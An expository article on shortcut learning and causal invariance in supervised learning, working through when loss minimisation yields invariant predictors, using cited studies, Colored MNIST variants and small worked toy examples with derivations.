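# Does Minimising Loss Yield Causally Invariant Predictors? Model Class and Shortcut Learning

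## What causal invariance is and what loss minimisation asks for

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input with a correct answer, the label. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors on those examples. A model with a low loss usually does well on new inputs of the same kind, but it can do badly on inputs from elsewhere, because it may use features that only happened to accompany the label in the training data. A causally invariant predictor avoids this problem because its output depends only on the features that determine the label, and so stays the same when incidental features change. Minimising the loss produces such a predictor only in some cases.

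The usual illustration is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. That is an anecdote, but the researchers also measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so the background at each site hardly changes. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of images from the ten sites it had trained on and 41.04% of images from new sites, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. That still left a large gap, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation (lighting and camera type also differ between sites). *WildIng* (2026) pairs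 the camera-trap images with photographs from the Serengeti to test animal recognition across continents.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, named this pattern shortcut learning. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One example is a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They also point out that the phenomenon is older than neural networks. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to tell colours apart but were smelling the paint.

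### Domains, loss and model class

A domain is one joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Source domains supply the training data, and target domains are where people use the model. Core features, such as the shape of a cow, have the same relation to the label in every domain considered, while the relation for spurious features, such as the grass around the cow, changes between domains. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. The link between cows and grass is real in both countries, and is called spurious only because its strength varies. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which domains someone chooses to consider.

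The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores a prediction $f(x)$ against the true label $y$. A common choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If that probability was 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and if it was 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. The average of the loss over a whole domain is the risk. Nobody can compute the risk exactly from a finite sample, so training minimises the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

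$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The model class $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the chosen architecture can express. A deep network has a much larger model class than a linear classifier on pixels. The Bayes predictor is the function of the input with the lowest risk on a domain, whether or not $\mathcal{F}$ contains it. When there are several source domains, ERM normally pools their examples. Arjovsky and colleagues object that pooling and shuffling discard information about which correlations varied between sources.

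But people usually want low risk in the worst domain the model might meet. This is impossible without some limit on the possible domains. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) explain why for two-class problems in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Whatever classifier a method returns, there could be a domain whose labels are always the opposite of that classifier's outputs, so it would be wrong every time. A theory of generalisation to new domains therefore has to begin with an assumption about what stays fixed.

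### A model of how the data arise

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, make that assumption explicit. Behind every input lie two hidden variables, the core factors $C$ and the non-core factors $V$. In domain $d$ the joint distribution is

$$P^d(C, V, X, Y) = P^d(C, V)\; P^*(X \mid C, V)\; P^*(Y \mid C)$$

In the cow example, nature and the photographer pick an animal together with a landscape, the camera turns the pair into pixels, and a person labels the image based only on the animal. The stars mark the two mechanisms that are the same in every domain: how factors produce an image, and how core factors produce a label. Only $P^d(C, V)$ changes, meaning how common each animal is and how often it appears in each landscape.

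That one change can shift the distribution of images $P(X)$, which the literature calls covariate shift, and the relation between landscape and label, $P(Y \mid V)$. It can also shift $P(Y \mid X)$, the best guess given the full image, which is called concept shift. This can happen even when the labelling mechanism never changes, because an image does not always determine its core factors. In a blurred picture, for example, the grass is evidence about the animal, and how good that evidence is depends on the domain.

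Causal invariance is then a condition on the predictor. Take an image $x$ that came from factors $(c, v)$, and another image $\tilde x$ that came from the same core factors and different non-core ones, $(c, \tilde v)$. A prediction model $\hat P$ is causally invariant if

$$\hat P(\hat Y \mid x) = \hat P(\hat Y \mid \tilde x)$$

for every such pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that, within their data model, this is equivalent to the output being a function of the core factors alone. The condition covers all combinations of factors, including those that never occur in the source domain. A data set with no cows on beaches contains no direct test of whether the model would treat one correctly.

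The same definition appears in robotics. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) considers a robot that picks up objects and writes the definition as $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, where $a$ is the action, $u$ might be the object's geometry and pose, and $v$ the background texture. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) explains that shortcuts become possible when $u$ and $v$ are statistically dependent in the training data.

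### Three notions of invariance

Authors use the word "invariant" for at least three properties, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define output invariance in counterfactual terms. The prediction for an input should be the same as it would have been if the irrelevant attribute had been different and everything else unchanged. For example, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a product review should not change a prediction of how helpful readers will find it. This is hard to verify from ordinary data because nobody observes both versions of the same review. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical independences that every output-invariant predictor must satisfy, but a predictor can satisfy them without being output-invariant.

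Whether a conditional is stable depends on the set of features, not on the model. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for sets of measured variables such that the distribution of $Y$ given those variables is identical in every environment (their word for a domain). The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set, provided that no environment interferes with $Y$ itself. Other sets may also meet this condition. If all the environments are identical, every set does, so grass would qualify in a collection where its link to cows never varied. Zhang and colleagues note that Peters and colleagues work with measured variables, whereas in an image the core and non-core factors are hidden and mixed together in the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues use a weaker condition that can be applied to learned features, which requires only that the expected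 label given the features match across domains.

Equal risk means that a predictor has the same expected loss in every domain. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes training methods that reduce the differences in risk between the source domains. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) defines a "risk invariant" set of predictors, which have equal risk across domains. Makar and colleagues study a family of domains in which only the link between the label and an irrelevant attribute varies and the proportions of the labels stay fixed, so any predictor that ignores the attribute has equal risk.

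Outside such a family, the implication does not hold. Suppose a classifier uses only the animal's features, not the landscape, and errs on 2% of adult cows and 20% of calves. Its error is 3.8% in a domain with 10% calves and 11% in a domain with 50% calves. Its risk nearly triples even though its outputs are invariant to scenery. This agrees with a theorem of Zhang and colleagues that the loss of a causally invariant model depends on the distribution of the core factors and not on that of the non-core factors. Equal risk does not guarantee output invariance either. A classifier that relies on grass has equal risk across two source domains if grass is equally reliable in both. A method that equalises risks can also do so by making predictions equally bad in every domain, a drawback that *Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges.

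None of the three guarantees accuracy. A predictor that returns "cow, probability 0.5" for every image is useless, but it is causally invariant because changing the background never alters its output. If half the images in each domain show cows, its risk is also equal across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a regression on no features is invariant but predicts weakly. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse a small problem with a two-bit input, one bit core and one spurious. In this problem, exactly two predictors pass their test of invariance, the constant zero and one that uses only the core bit. Causal invariance is therefore useful only when the loss is also low.

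### Two small examples

Two artificial problems are simple enough to work through by hand. Every variable takes the value $-1$ or $+1$. $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coins, and the core feature is their product, $Z = AB$. The label $Y$ equals $Z$ with probability 0.75 in every domain. The predictor receives $A$, $B$ and a spurious cue $S$, but not $Z$. Neither coin alone carries information about $Z$, so a predictor has to combine them to recover $Z$.

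The examples differ in where the cue comes from. In the core-copy example, $S$ equals $Z$ with probability 0.9, and the copying errors are independent of $Y$. In the label-copy example, $S$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.9 and is independent of $Z$ given $Y$. A mark that a clinic adds to a scan after the diagnosis would behave like this. In the target domain, both probabilities drop from 0.9 to 0.1 and nothing else changes.

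| | Core-copy example | Label-copy example |
|---|---|---|
| What $S$ copies | the core feature $Z$ | the label $Y$ |
| Accuracy of the copy, source / target | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| $Z$ agrees with $Y$, source / target | 75% / 75% | 75% / 75% |
| $S$ agrees with $Y$, source / target | 70% / 30% | 90% / 10% |

The 70% in the core-copy column is the chance that the copies are both right or both wrong: $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. In both examples, the rule "output $AB$" is causally invariant and is right 75% of the time in each domain. A constant guess is also invariant and is right half the time.

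Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input is independent of the label given those features, and partially informative otherwise. $Z$ is fully informative in the core-copy example, even though a quarter of the labels disagree with it, but only partially informative in the label-copy example. Ahuja and colleagues think that invariant features are fully informative in most data sets labelled by people, since annotators look at the object, with exceptions such as blurred pictures where the annotator relies on the background. The data model of Zhang and colleagues fits the core-copy example but not the label-copy example, because the input in the latter contains information about the label that did not pass through the core factors.

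The label-copy numbers follow Colored MNIST, a well-known test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a binary label based on its digit, flipped that label 25% of the time, and then coloured the image red or green according to the final label. The colour was wrong for 10% of images in one training domain, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. Much other work starts from an easier case, in which core features predict the training labels perfectly and spurious features only imperfectly. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) is one example.

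### What the loss measures

In the ERM formula, the loss on each example depends only on the prediction and the label, regardless of which features produced the prediction. Two functions that give the same outputs on the source data therefore have the same loss, even if one uses the animal and the other uses the grass. If using the grass improves predictions on the source domain, it lowers the loss.

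Geirhos and colleagues show the first possibility with a toy data set of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. Nothing in the images indicated that people intended the first rule. A standard three-layer fully connected network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

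The question is when the function with the lowest loss on the source domain, or the function that training reaches, is also causally invariant. Training for longer does not always help. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a paper on generating audio and video, includes a synthetic experiment on this. Longer training moved a model towards the causal solution when the strength of the spurious correlation was 0.95 or less, but further into the shortcut when the correlation was perfect.

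## When the lowest-loss predictor is causally invariant

Suppose that ERM has unlimited data from the source domain and a model class that contains every function of the input. It then returns the Bayes predictor of that domain. This idealised setting excludes the shortcuts that small samples, narrow architectures and gradient descent can cause, so if the model uses a spurious feature, it is because the feature lowers the loss.

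For squared loss, the Bayes predictor follows from the expected loss at a single input $x$. If the prediction there is $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2 \mid X=x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X=x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x] - a\big)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because the average deviation of $Y$ from its conditional mean is zero. The variance does not depend on $a$, and the square is zero only at $a = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$. If the model is unrestricted, we can choose $a$ separately for every input, so the Bayes predictor is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$.

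For cross-entropy, also called log loss, the model outputs a distribution $q$ over labels, and the expected loss at $x$ is

$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log q(y) = H\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing $x$. By Gibbs' inequality, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $P(\cdot \mid x)$. So the Bayes predictor for log loss is $P(Y \mid X)$. With labels $-1$ and $+1$, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = 2P(Y{=}1 \mid x) - 1$, so the two losses give the same predictor on different scales.

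The lowest-loss predictor is therefore causally invariant when the source domain's own conditional, $P^s(Y \mid X)$, happens not to vary with the spurious features.

### Images that do and do not reveal their core factors

In the data model of Zhang and colleagues, the image $x$ matters for prediction only as evidence about the core factors $c$. Summing over the core factors that could lie behind an image gives

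$$P^s(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P^*(y \mid c)\, P^s(c \mid x)$$

The first term is the fixed labelling mechanism. The second, $P^s(c \mid x)$, is the best guess about the core factors in the source domain, and by Bayes' rule

$$P^s(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_v P^*(x \mid c, v)\,P^s(c, v)}{\sum_{c'}\sum_v P^*(x \mid c', v)\,P^s(c', v)}$$

This contains $P^s(c,v)$, which describes how often each animal appears in each landscape. It is the only place where the source correlation can enter the prediction.

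If an image determines its core factors, the lowest-loss predictor does not depend on the correlation between those factors and the landscape. Let $c(x)$ be the core factors of a clear image $x$. Then $P^s(c(x) \mid x) = 1$ whatever the landscape, and the formula reduces to $P^s(y \mid x) = P^*(y \mid c(x))$. Even if 99% of the cows in the source domain stand on grass, the lowest-loss predictor makes the same prediction for a clear image of a cow on sand as for one on grass. This holds only if clear images of cows on sand occur in the source domain, since the loss places no constraint on inputs that never occur there.

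Zhang and colleagues prove that any model that minimises the source loss equals $P^*(y \mid c)$ on every combination of core and non-core factors in the source domain, so it is also optimal in a target domain with no new combinations. They consider the requirement of no new combinations very strong. Their proof applies Gibbs' inequality to each combination separately, which works only if all the values of the core factors that could have produced a given image have the same label distribution. The theorem leaves this condition implicit. It allows an image in which a cow's breed is unclear, if the label is just "cow", but not one in which the animal could be either a cow or a camel.

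The condition fails when the pictures are too blurred to show the species. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, and every animal appears as a brown smudge that fits both species equally well. In the source domain, 90% of the animals on grass are cows and 90% of the animals on sand are camels. The formula then gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 when the smudge is on grass and 0.1 when the same smudge is on sand, for a log loss of 0.33. A causally invariant predictor has to give both pictures the same probability. Its lowest possible log loss is 0.69, at a probability of 0.5. The lowest-loss predictor is therefore not invariant, and the gap between the two losses depends on how well the landscape predicts the species. If the percentages swap in the target domain, the loss of the source's Bayes predictor rises to 2.08, while that of the invariant predictor stays at 0.69.

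Adding clear pictures to the collection makes the conflict worse under the strict definition. A causally invariant predictor must give the same output for a clear picture of a cow as for a blurred one. If the blurred picture could equally well show a camel, its output must also match the output for a clear picture of a camel. Only a predictor that never distinguishes cows from camels meets both requirements. For such data, it is more useful to require that the output depend only on what the image shows about the animal.

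### Where the cue comes from

Blur is only one reason a cue might contain information about the label that the core features lack. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) compare several causal structures in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, and a simplified version of their regression model shows how the structures differ. Let the label be $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ is a core feature and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, and let $X_2$ be the cue. All noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero and, in the source domain, variance 1.

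A cue that is independent of $\varepsilon$ is harmless. It may correlate strongly with $X_1$, as pasture does with cows, but it adds no information about the target once $X_1$ is known, so the Bayes predictor is $X_1$ alone in every domain.

Now let the cue be an effect of the label, $X_2 = Y + N$, where $N$ is further noise. A mark that a clinic adds after the diagnosis has this structure, which is called anticausal because the model predicts a cause from its effect. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $\varepsilon + N$, so it contains information about $\varepsilon$, and the Bayes predictor becomes $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$. Its squared error on the source domain is 0.5, half the error of the invariant predictor $X_1$. If the variance of $N$ rises to 9 in the target domain, the same predictor has an error of 2.5, while $X_1$ still has an error of 1. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues point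 out that any non-zero weight on such a cue lets the error grow without bound in domains where the cue takes extreme values.

A hidden common cause of the label and the cue also produces a shortcut. In the simplest version, the cue contains the label's noise, $X_2 = \varepsilon + N$, and the Bayes predictor is $X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$. The weight on the core feature is now correct, but the predictor still uses the cue. Veitch and colleagues give an example with product reviews. If book reviewers are more positive than clothing reviewers, and readers of book reviews also vote "helpful" more readily, then positive sentiment predicts helpfulness without causing it.

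Whether a hidden cause prevents the lowest-loss predictor from being causally invariant depends on which variables the cause affects. In Zhang and colleagues' data model, a hidden cause may link the animal to the landscape. This does no harm when the image is clear, because the hidden cause influences the label only through the animal. In the review example, the hidden cause influences the label by another route.

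The damage from a hidden common cause can be small in practice. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues fitted linear regressions with ten input variables and measured how far the ERM weights were from those of the ideal invariant predictor. With 2,000 samples, the distance was 0.018 when the cue was harmless, 0.07 when a hidden common cause was present, and 0.77 when the cue was an effect of the label. They attribute the small distance under a hidden common cause to a small asymptotic bias in that particular set-up, so the result does not show that hidden common causes generally do little damage.

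Selection can also create correlations. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts the score within the data set, even if it is unrelated to quality among films in general.

Whether selection affects the Bayes predictor depends on how noisy the label is. Suppose that the core features make label 1 correct with probability $p$ and that the cue points to label 0. The data set keeps an example with probability $1-\psi$ if cue and label match and with probability $\psi$ if they do not. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues work out the resulting conditional:

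$$P(Y{=}1 \mid x) = \frac{p\,\psi}{p\,\psi + (1-p)(1-\psi)}$$

If $p = 1$, the probability is 1 for every $\psi$ above zero, because selection changes how common each example is but not its label. If $p = 0.75$, the probability is 0.25 at $\psi = 0.1$ and 0.96 at $\psi = 0.9$, so the best prediction for the same input reverses between domains. If $p = 0.99$, the probability rises only from 0.92 to nearly 1. The same selection process therefore does almost no harm when labels are clean but a lot when they are noisy.

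Ignoring the spurious features is not always enough. Zhang and colleagues consider a variant of their model where the label causes the core factors and the proportions of the labels differ between domains. Suppose that 90% of people with a disease have a rash, as do 10% of healthy people. If half the people in the source domain have the disease, a person with a rash has it with probability 0.9. If only 1% of people in the target domain have it, that probability is about 0.08. A predictor that uses only the rash doesn't rely on a shortcut, but its source-optimal probabilities are badly wrong in the target domain. Training on the source domain alone cannot correct them, because the source data contain no information about the new proportion.

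### Full and partial information

The direction of the causal arrows matters less, then, than whether the cue still helps to predict the label for someone who already has the core features. This is the distinction that Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues draw between fully and partially informative invariant features. Write $\Phi(X)$ for the core features of an input. If they are fully informative, then

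$$P^s(Y \mid X) = P^s(Y \mid \Phi(X)) = P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$$

where the last expression has no domain label because the relation between core features and label is the same everywhere. The lowest-loss predictor is then invariant on the source support. The converse also holds for log loss: if the lowest-loss predictor depends only on $\Phi(X)$, the rest of the input must be uninformative in the source domain once $\Phi(X)$ is available.

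If the core features are only partially informative in the source domain, an invariant predictor has a higher loss there. For squared loss, the best predictor based on core features exceeds the minimum by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]\big)^2\Big]$$

This is the average squared change in the prediction when the cue becomes available, so a more reliable cue makes invariance more expensive.

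Ahuja, Wang and colleagues give a reason to ignore the cue even when using it would lower the loss. Suppose that the variance of the label given the core features is $\xi^2$ in every domain, and that in at least one possible domain the cue adds nothing. In that domain no predictor can have a squared error below $\xi^2$. The predictor $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ has an error of exactly $\xi^2$ in all domains, so no other predictor has a lower worst-case error. The argument depends on the model possibly being used in a domain where the cue adds nothing, so someone who is confident that the cue will stay reliable wherever the model is used has no reason to ignore it.

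Finding the best invariant predictor on the source domain would be of little use if a different one were best on the target domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that the same predictor is best on both if the domains share the same causal structure and the same proportions of labels, and the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, two more conditions must hold. First, the association with the irrelevant attribute must be "purely spurious", meaning that the attribute and the part of the text it does not influence together contain everything the text reveals about the label. Second, there must be either no hidden common cause, or no selection and a hidden cause whose effect is simply added to the label. This last restriction rules out interactions. For example, if detail made book reviews more helpful and clothing reviews less so, its effect would depend on the mix of products, and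 a model could not learn it for a new mix.

### Variants of Colored MNIST

The original Colored MNIST data set mixes label noise with a colour that copies the noisy label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built three more versions to separate the causal structures. All use two source domains and one target domain where the relation between colour and label reverses.

In the selection version, the labels contain no added noise. The researchers gave each digit a random colour and then kept mostly the pairs in which colour and label matched. In each domain, colour agrees with the label exactly as often as in the original data set. But the digit fully determines the label, so $P(Y \mid X)$ does not change.

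In the confounded version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels and made the colour depend on whether the label was flipped, not on the label itself. If the two classes are equally common, colour alone does not help predict the label, so a check for correlation between them would find none. Colour helps only in combination with the digit, by indicating whether the label was flipped, yet the Bayes predictor relies heavily on it. A hybrid version combines the confounded mechanism with the original one.

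A small fully connected network trained by ERM had the following error rates in the target domain:

| Training images | Selection | Original (colour copies label) | Confounded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 78% | 65% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 75% | 67% | 62% |
| 60,000 | 8% | 72% | 68% | 60% |

In the selection version, more data moved the network steadily towards the invariant solution, even though colour was as strongly correlated with the label as in the original. In the other versions, sixty times as much data made little difference. The theory predicts this, since more data brings ERM closer to the Bayes predictor, which uses colour in those versions.

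The results do not match the theory exactly, however. With the two source domains pooled, the Bayes predictor would misclassify 90% of the target images in both the original and the confounded versions, and the ideal invariant predictor would misclassify 25%. The networks' error rates fell between these two. The networks were trained on a finite data set with a penalty on large weights, so they had probably not reached the lowest possible source loss.

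Ahuja and co-authors give conflicting accounts of the selection version in two papers. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues list it among the cases where ERM fails, but the experiments in the earlier paper show an error of 8% that was still falling. A theorem in the later paper supports the more favourable account. It shows that ERM succeeds in linear classification if the core features are fully informative and cleanly separate the classes, and if every combination of core and spurious features in the target domain also occurs in the source domains. The selection version is not a linear problem, but both colours occur with both labels. Too little data or incomplete training therefore explains failure on this data set better than the loss function does.

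The selection version is more realistic for images that people labelled, although Ahuja, Wang and colleagues add that the annotators in different domains should resemble each other. If two hospitals define a disease differently, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes between them however clear the scans are.

### Solving the two small examples

In both the core-copy and label-copy examples, the input is $(A, B, S)$ and the core feature $Z = AB$ agrees with the label 75% of the time. An unrestricted model can compute $AB$, so we only need to work out the conditional mean.

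In the core-copy example, $Z$ is fully informative, so the cue has nothing to add:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A,B,S] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] = (0.75 - 0.25)\,Z = 0.5\,AB$$

The minimiser has a squared error of $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and an accuracy of 75% in both the source and target domains. It gives $S$ no weight, although $S$ alone predicts 70% of the source labels correctly.

In the label-copy example, $S$ agrees with the label 90% of the time, independently of $Z$ given the label. The evidence therefore multiplies. $Z$ contributes odds of 3 to 1 and $S$ odds of 9 to 1. If both equal $+1$, the odds for $Y=+1$ are 27 to 1 and the conditional mean is $26/28 \approx 0.929$. If $S=+1$ and $Z=-1$, the odds are 9 to 3 and the mean is 0.5. The remaining two cases are mirror images, and a single formula fits all four:

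$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A,B,S] = 0.714\,S + 0.214\,AB$$

Since the weight on $S$ is larger, the predicted class always follows $S$.

| | Core-copy example | Label-copy example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-loss predictor on the source domain | $0.5AB$ | $0.714S + 0.214AB$ |
| Squared error, source / target | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 2.36 |
| Accuracy, source / target | 75% / 75% | 90% / 10% |

In the label-copy example, the invariant predictor $0.5AB$ would have an error of 0.75 in both domains. That is 0.43 more than the source domain's lowest-loss predictor has on the source, but that predictor has an error of 2.36 on the target, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero for every input. The target domain's own lowest-loss predictor, $-0.714S + 0.214AB$, also uses the cue, but with the opposite sign.

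The two examples differ in whether $S$ still predicts $Y$ among inputs with the same value of $AB$. Anyone who can measure the core feature can check this on the source data alone. The strength of the cue's correlation with the label does not distinguish the examples. If the cue in the label-copy example agreed with the label only 70% of the time, as it does in the core-copy example, the minimiser would be $0.313S + 0.438AB$. The cue's weight would then be 0.313, compared with zero in the core-copy example.

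### Shortcut weight, shortcut rule and failure

With the weaker 70% cue, the label-copy predictor puts weight on the shortcut, but its predicted class follows $AB$. Its classifications are therefore causally invariant, but the predictor as a whole is not, because its probabilities vary with the cue. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives exact conditions for the steps from using a cue to failing because of it.

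The model has two binary inputs, a core feature $Z$ and a cue $S$, and classifies by the sign of $w_Z Z + w_S S$. Training minimises the average log loss plus a ridge penalty, a multiple of $w_Z^2 + w_S^2$ that discourages large weights. The correlation between the cue and the label, $\rho = \mathbb{E}[SY]$, differs between domains. If the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, $\rho = 0.8$.

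In the first theorem, the core feature always equals the label and the cue has an average correlation $\rho_{\text{train}}$ between 0 and 1 in the source domains. The Bayes predictor ignores $S$ here because $Z$ settles the label. But the trained weights always satisfy $0 < w_S < w_Z$. The reason lies in the slope of the loss at $w_S = 0$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_S} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{train}}}{1 + e^{w_Z}}$$

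This is negative for every finite $w_Z$, so some weight on the cue always lowers the loss. The penalty keeps $w_Z$ finite, so the model is not fully certain of its correct answers, and the cue raises its confidence on most source examples. Because $w_Z$ stays larger than the weight on the cue, the classifier makes no errors in any domain, even one where the cue is always wrong. A reversed cue only reduces the margin. A trained model can therefore respond to a spurious feature without misclassifying anything.

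In the second theorem the core feature is noisy, with correlation $\gamma = \mathbb{E}[ZY]$, and the errors of $Z$ and $S$ are independent given the label. Li compares any pair of weights with the pair obtained by exchanging them:

$$L(w_Z, w_S) - L(w_S, w_Z) = \frac{\rho_{\text{train}} - \gamma}{2}\,(w_Z - w_S)$$

If the cue $S$ is the better predictor in training ($\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma$), swapping the two weights in any solution with more weight on $Z$ lowers the loss. The swap leaves the ridge penalty unchanged, so the penalty cannot prevent this. The trained classifier then follows $S$ on every input. The switch from $Z$ to $S$ occurs exactly at $\rho_{\text{train}} = \gamma$, whatever the strength of the penalty.

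The label-copy example fits this theorem once the model has $Z = AB$ as an input. The log-odds of its exact solution are $1.10\,Z + 2.20\,S$, so a linear score can represent that solution exactly. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.8$, the example is well past the switch.

The switch does harm only if the cue's correlation in the target domain, $\rho_{\text{test}}$, falls below $\gamma$, because the error of the shortcut rule exceeds that of the core rule by $(\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}})/2$. If $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is negative, the shortcut rule does worse than chance. Li illustrates this with $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$. In a target domain with $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, the shortcut rule misclassifies 15% of inputs and the core rule 22.5%, so the shortcut rule is preferable. In a domain with $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$, the shortcut rule misclassifies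 65%.

More data does not help in this situation. Li considers a simpler learner that only chooses between the two rules by counting errors, and derives a lower bound on the probability that it picks the shortcut. With the values above, the bound is 54% for 100 examples and 99% for 600. Variation in the cue's reliability between source domains does not help either, because pooled training depends only on the average correlation. Two domains with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 lead to the same weights as one domain with 0.7. Methods that add invariance constraints try to use the variation that pooling discards.

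The threshold at $\gamma$ depends on the two features erring independently given the label. In the core-copy example they do not, because $S$ is connected to the label only through $Z$. The cue $S$ therefore cannot predict the label better than $Z$ does, and as long as the copy is imperfect, its weight in the Bayes predictor is zero, however closely it copies $Z$.

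## When the source data leave several predictors with the same loss

The support of a domain is the set of inputs that occur there with positive probability. The source loss averages only over the source support, so changing a predictor's outputs elsewhere does not change its loss. In the core-copy example, the cue was wrong 10% of the time, so the source support contained all eight combinations of $A$, $B$ and $S$. The data therefore determined the best prediction for every input.

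Suppose instead that $S$ equals $Z = AB$ without exception in the source domain. Only the four combinations with $S = AB$ now occur, and an unrestricted model can output anything on the other four. A small family of predictors is enough to see the problem:

$$f_a = a\,AB + (0.5 - a)\,S$$

On the source domain the two terms add up to $0.5AB$ for every value of $a$, so every member of the family has the minimum squared error of 0.75. In a target domain where $S = -Z$, the prediction becomes $(2a - 0.5)Z$. Because $Z$ agrees with the label 75% of the time, a prediction $cZ$ has an error of $1 - c + c^2$, and the members of the family come apart:

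| Weight on $AB$ | Weight on $S$ | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The predictor with equal weights has the smallest sum of squared weights (the minimum norm), and gradient descent on these two features reaches it when started from zero. In the target domain, its two terms cancel, so it outputs zero for every input. Giving up the cue raised the source loss in the label-copy example, but here it leaves that loss unchanged, so minimising the loss does not favour giving up the cue.

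Rare exceptions to the correlation make the minimiser unique again, but only by a small margin. If $S$ differs from $Z$ in 1% of source examples, the invariant predictor has the lowest error, 0.75, while the predictor that uses only the cue has an error of 0.76. The two would differ on about ten examples in a held-out set of 1,000 source examples. Such near-ties are probably more common in real data than exact ties.

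### What low loss needs in addition

Zhang and colleagues give three conditions that together make a predictor optimal on a target domain: the predictor has the lowest possible source loss, it is causally invariant, and every value of the core factors in the target domain also occurs in the source domain.

The proof is short. Take a target image $\tilde x$ of a cow on a beach, with core factors $c$. Since the source domain contains the same core factors, it has some image $x$ of such a cow, perhaps on grass. Then

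$$\hat P(y \mid \tilde x) = \hat P(y \mid x) = P^*(y \mid c)$$

The left equality follows from causal invariance, and the right one follows from the lowest source loss. The result is the true label distribution for that cow, which no predictor can improve on. The same steps work for every target image, including those with landscapes that never appeared in training.

The argument fails if any one of the conditions is missing. A constant predictor is invariant, but its source loss is too high. A predictor that relies on grass can have the lowest source loss if every cow in the source domain stands on grass and nothing else does. If zebras appear only in the target domain, there is no source image $x$ to start from. Zhang and colleagues accept this last limit. In their framework, a model can learn to handle new landscapes and new pairings, but not new core factors.

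Minimising loss ensures only the first condition, and only if the model class is rich enough and training succeeds. Whether the source domain contains the right core factors depends on who collected the data. Something else must ensure causal invariance. In the altered example, both values of $Z$ occur in the source domain and every $f_a$ has the lowest loss, but only $a = 0.5$ gives an invariant predictor.

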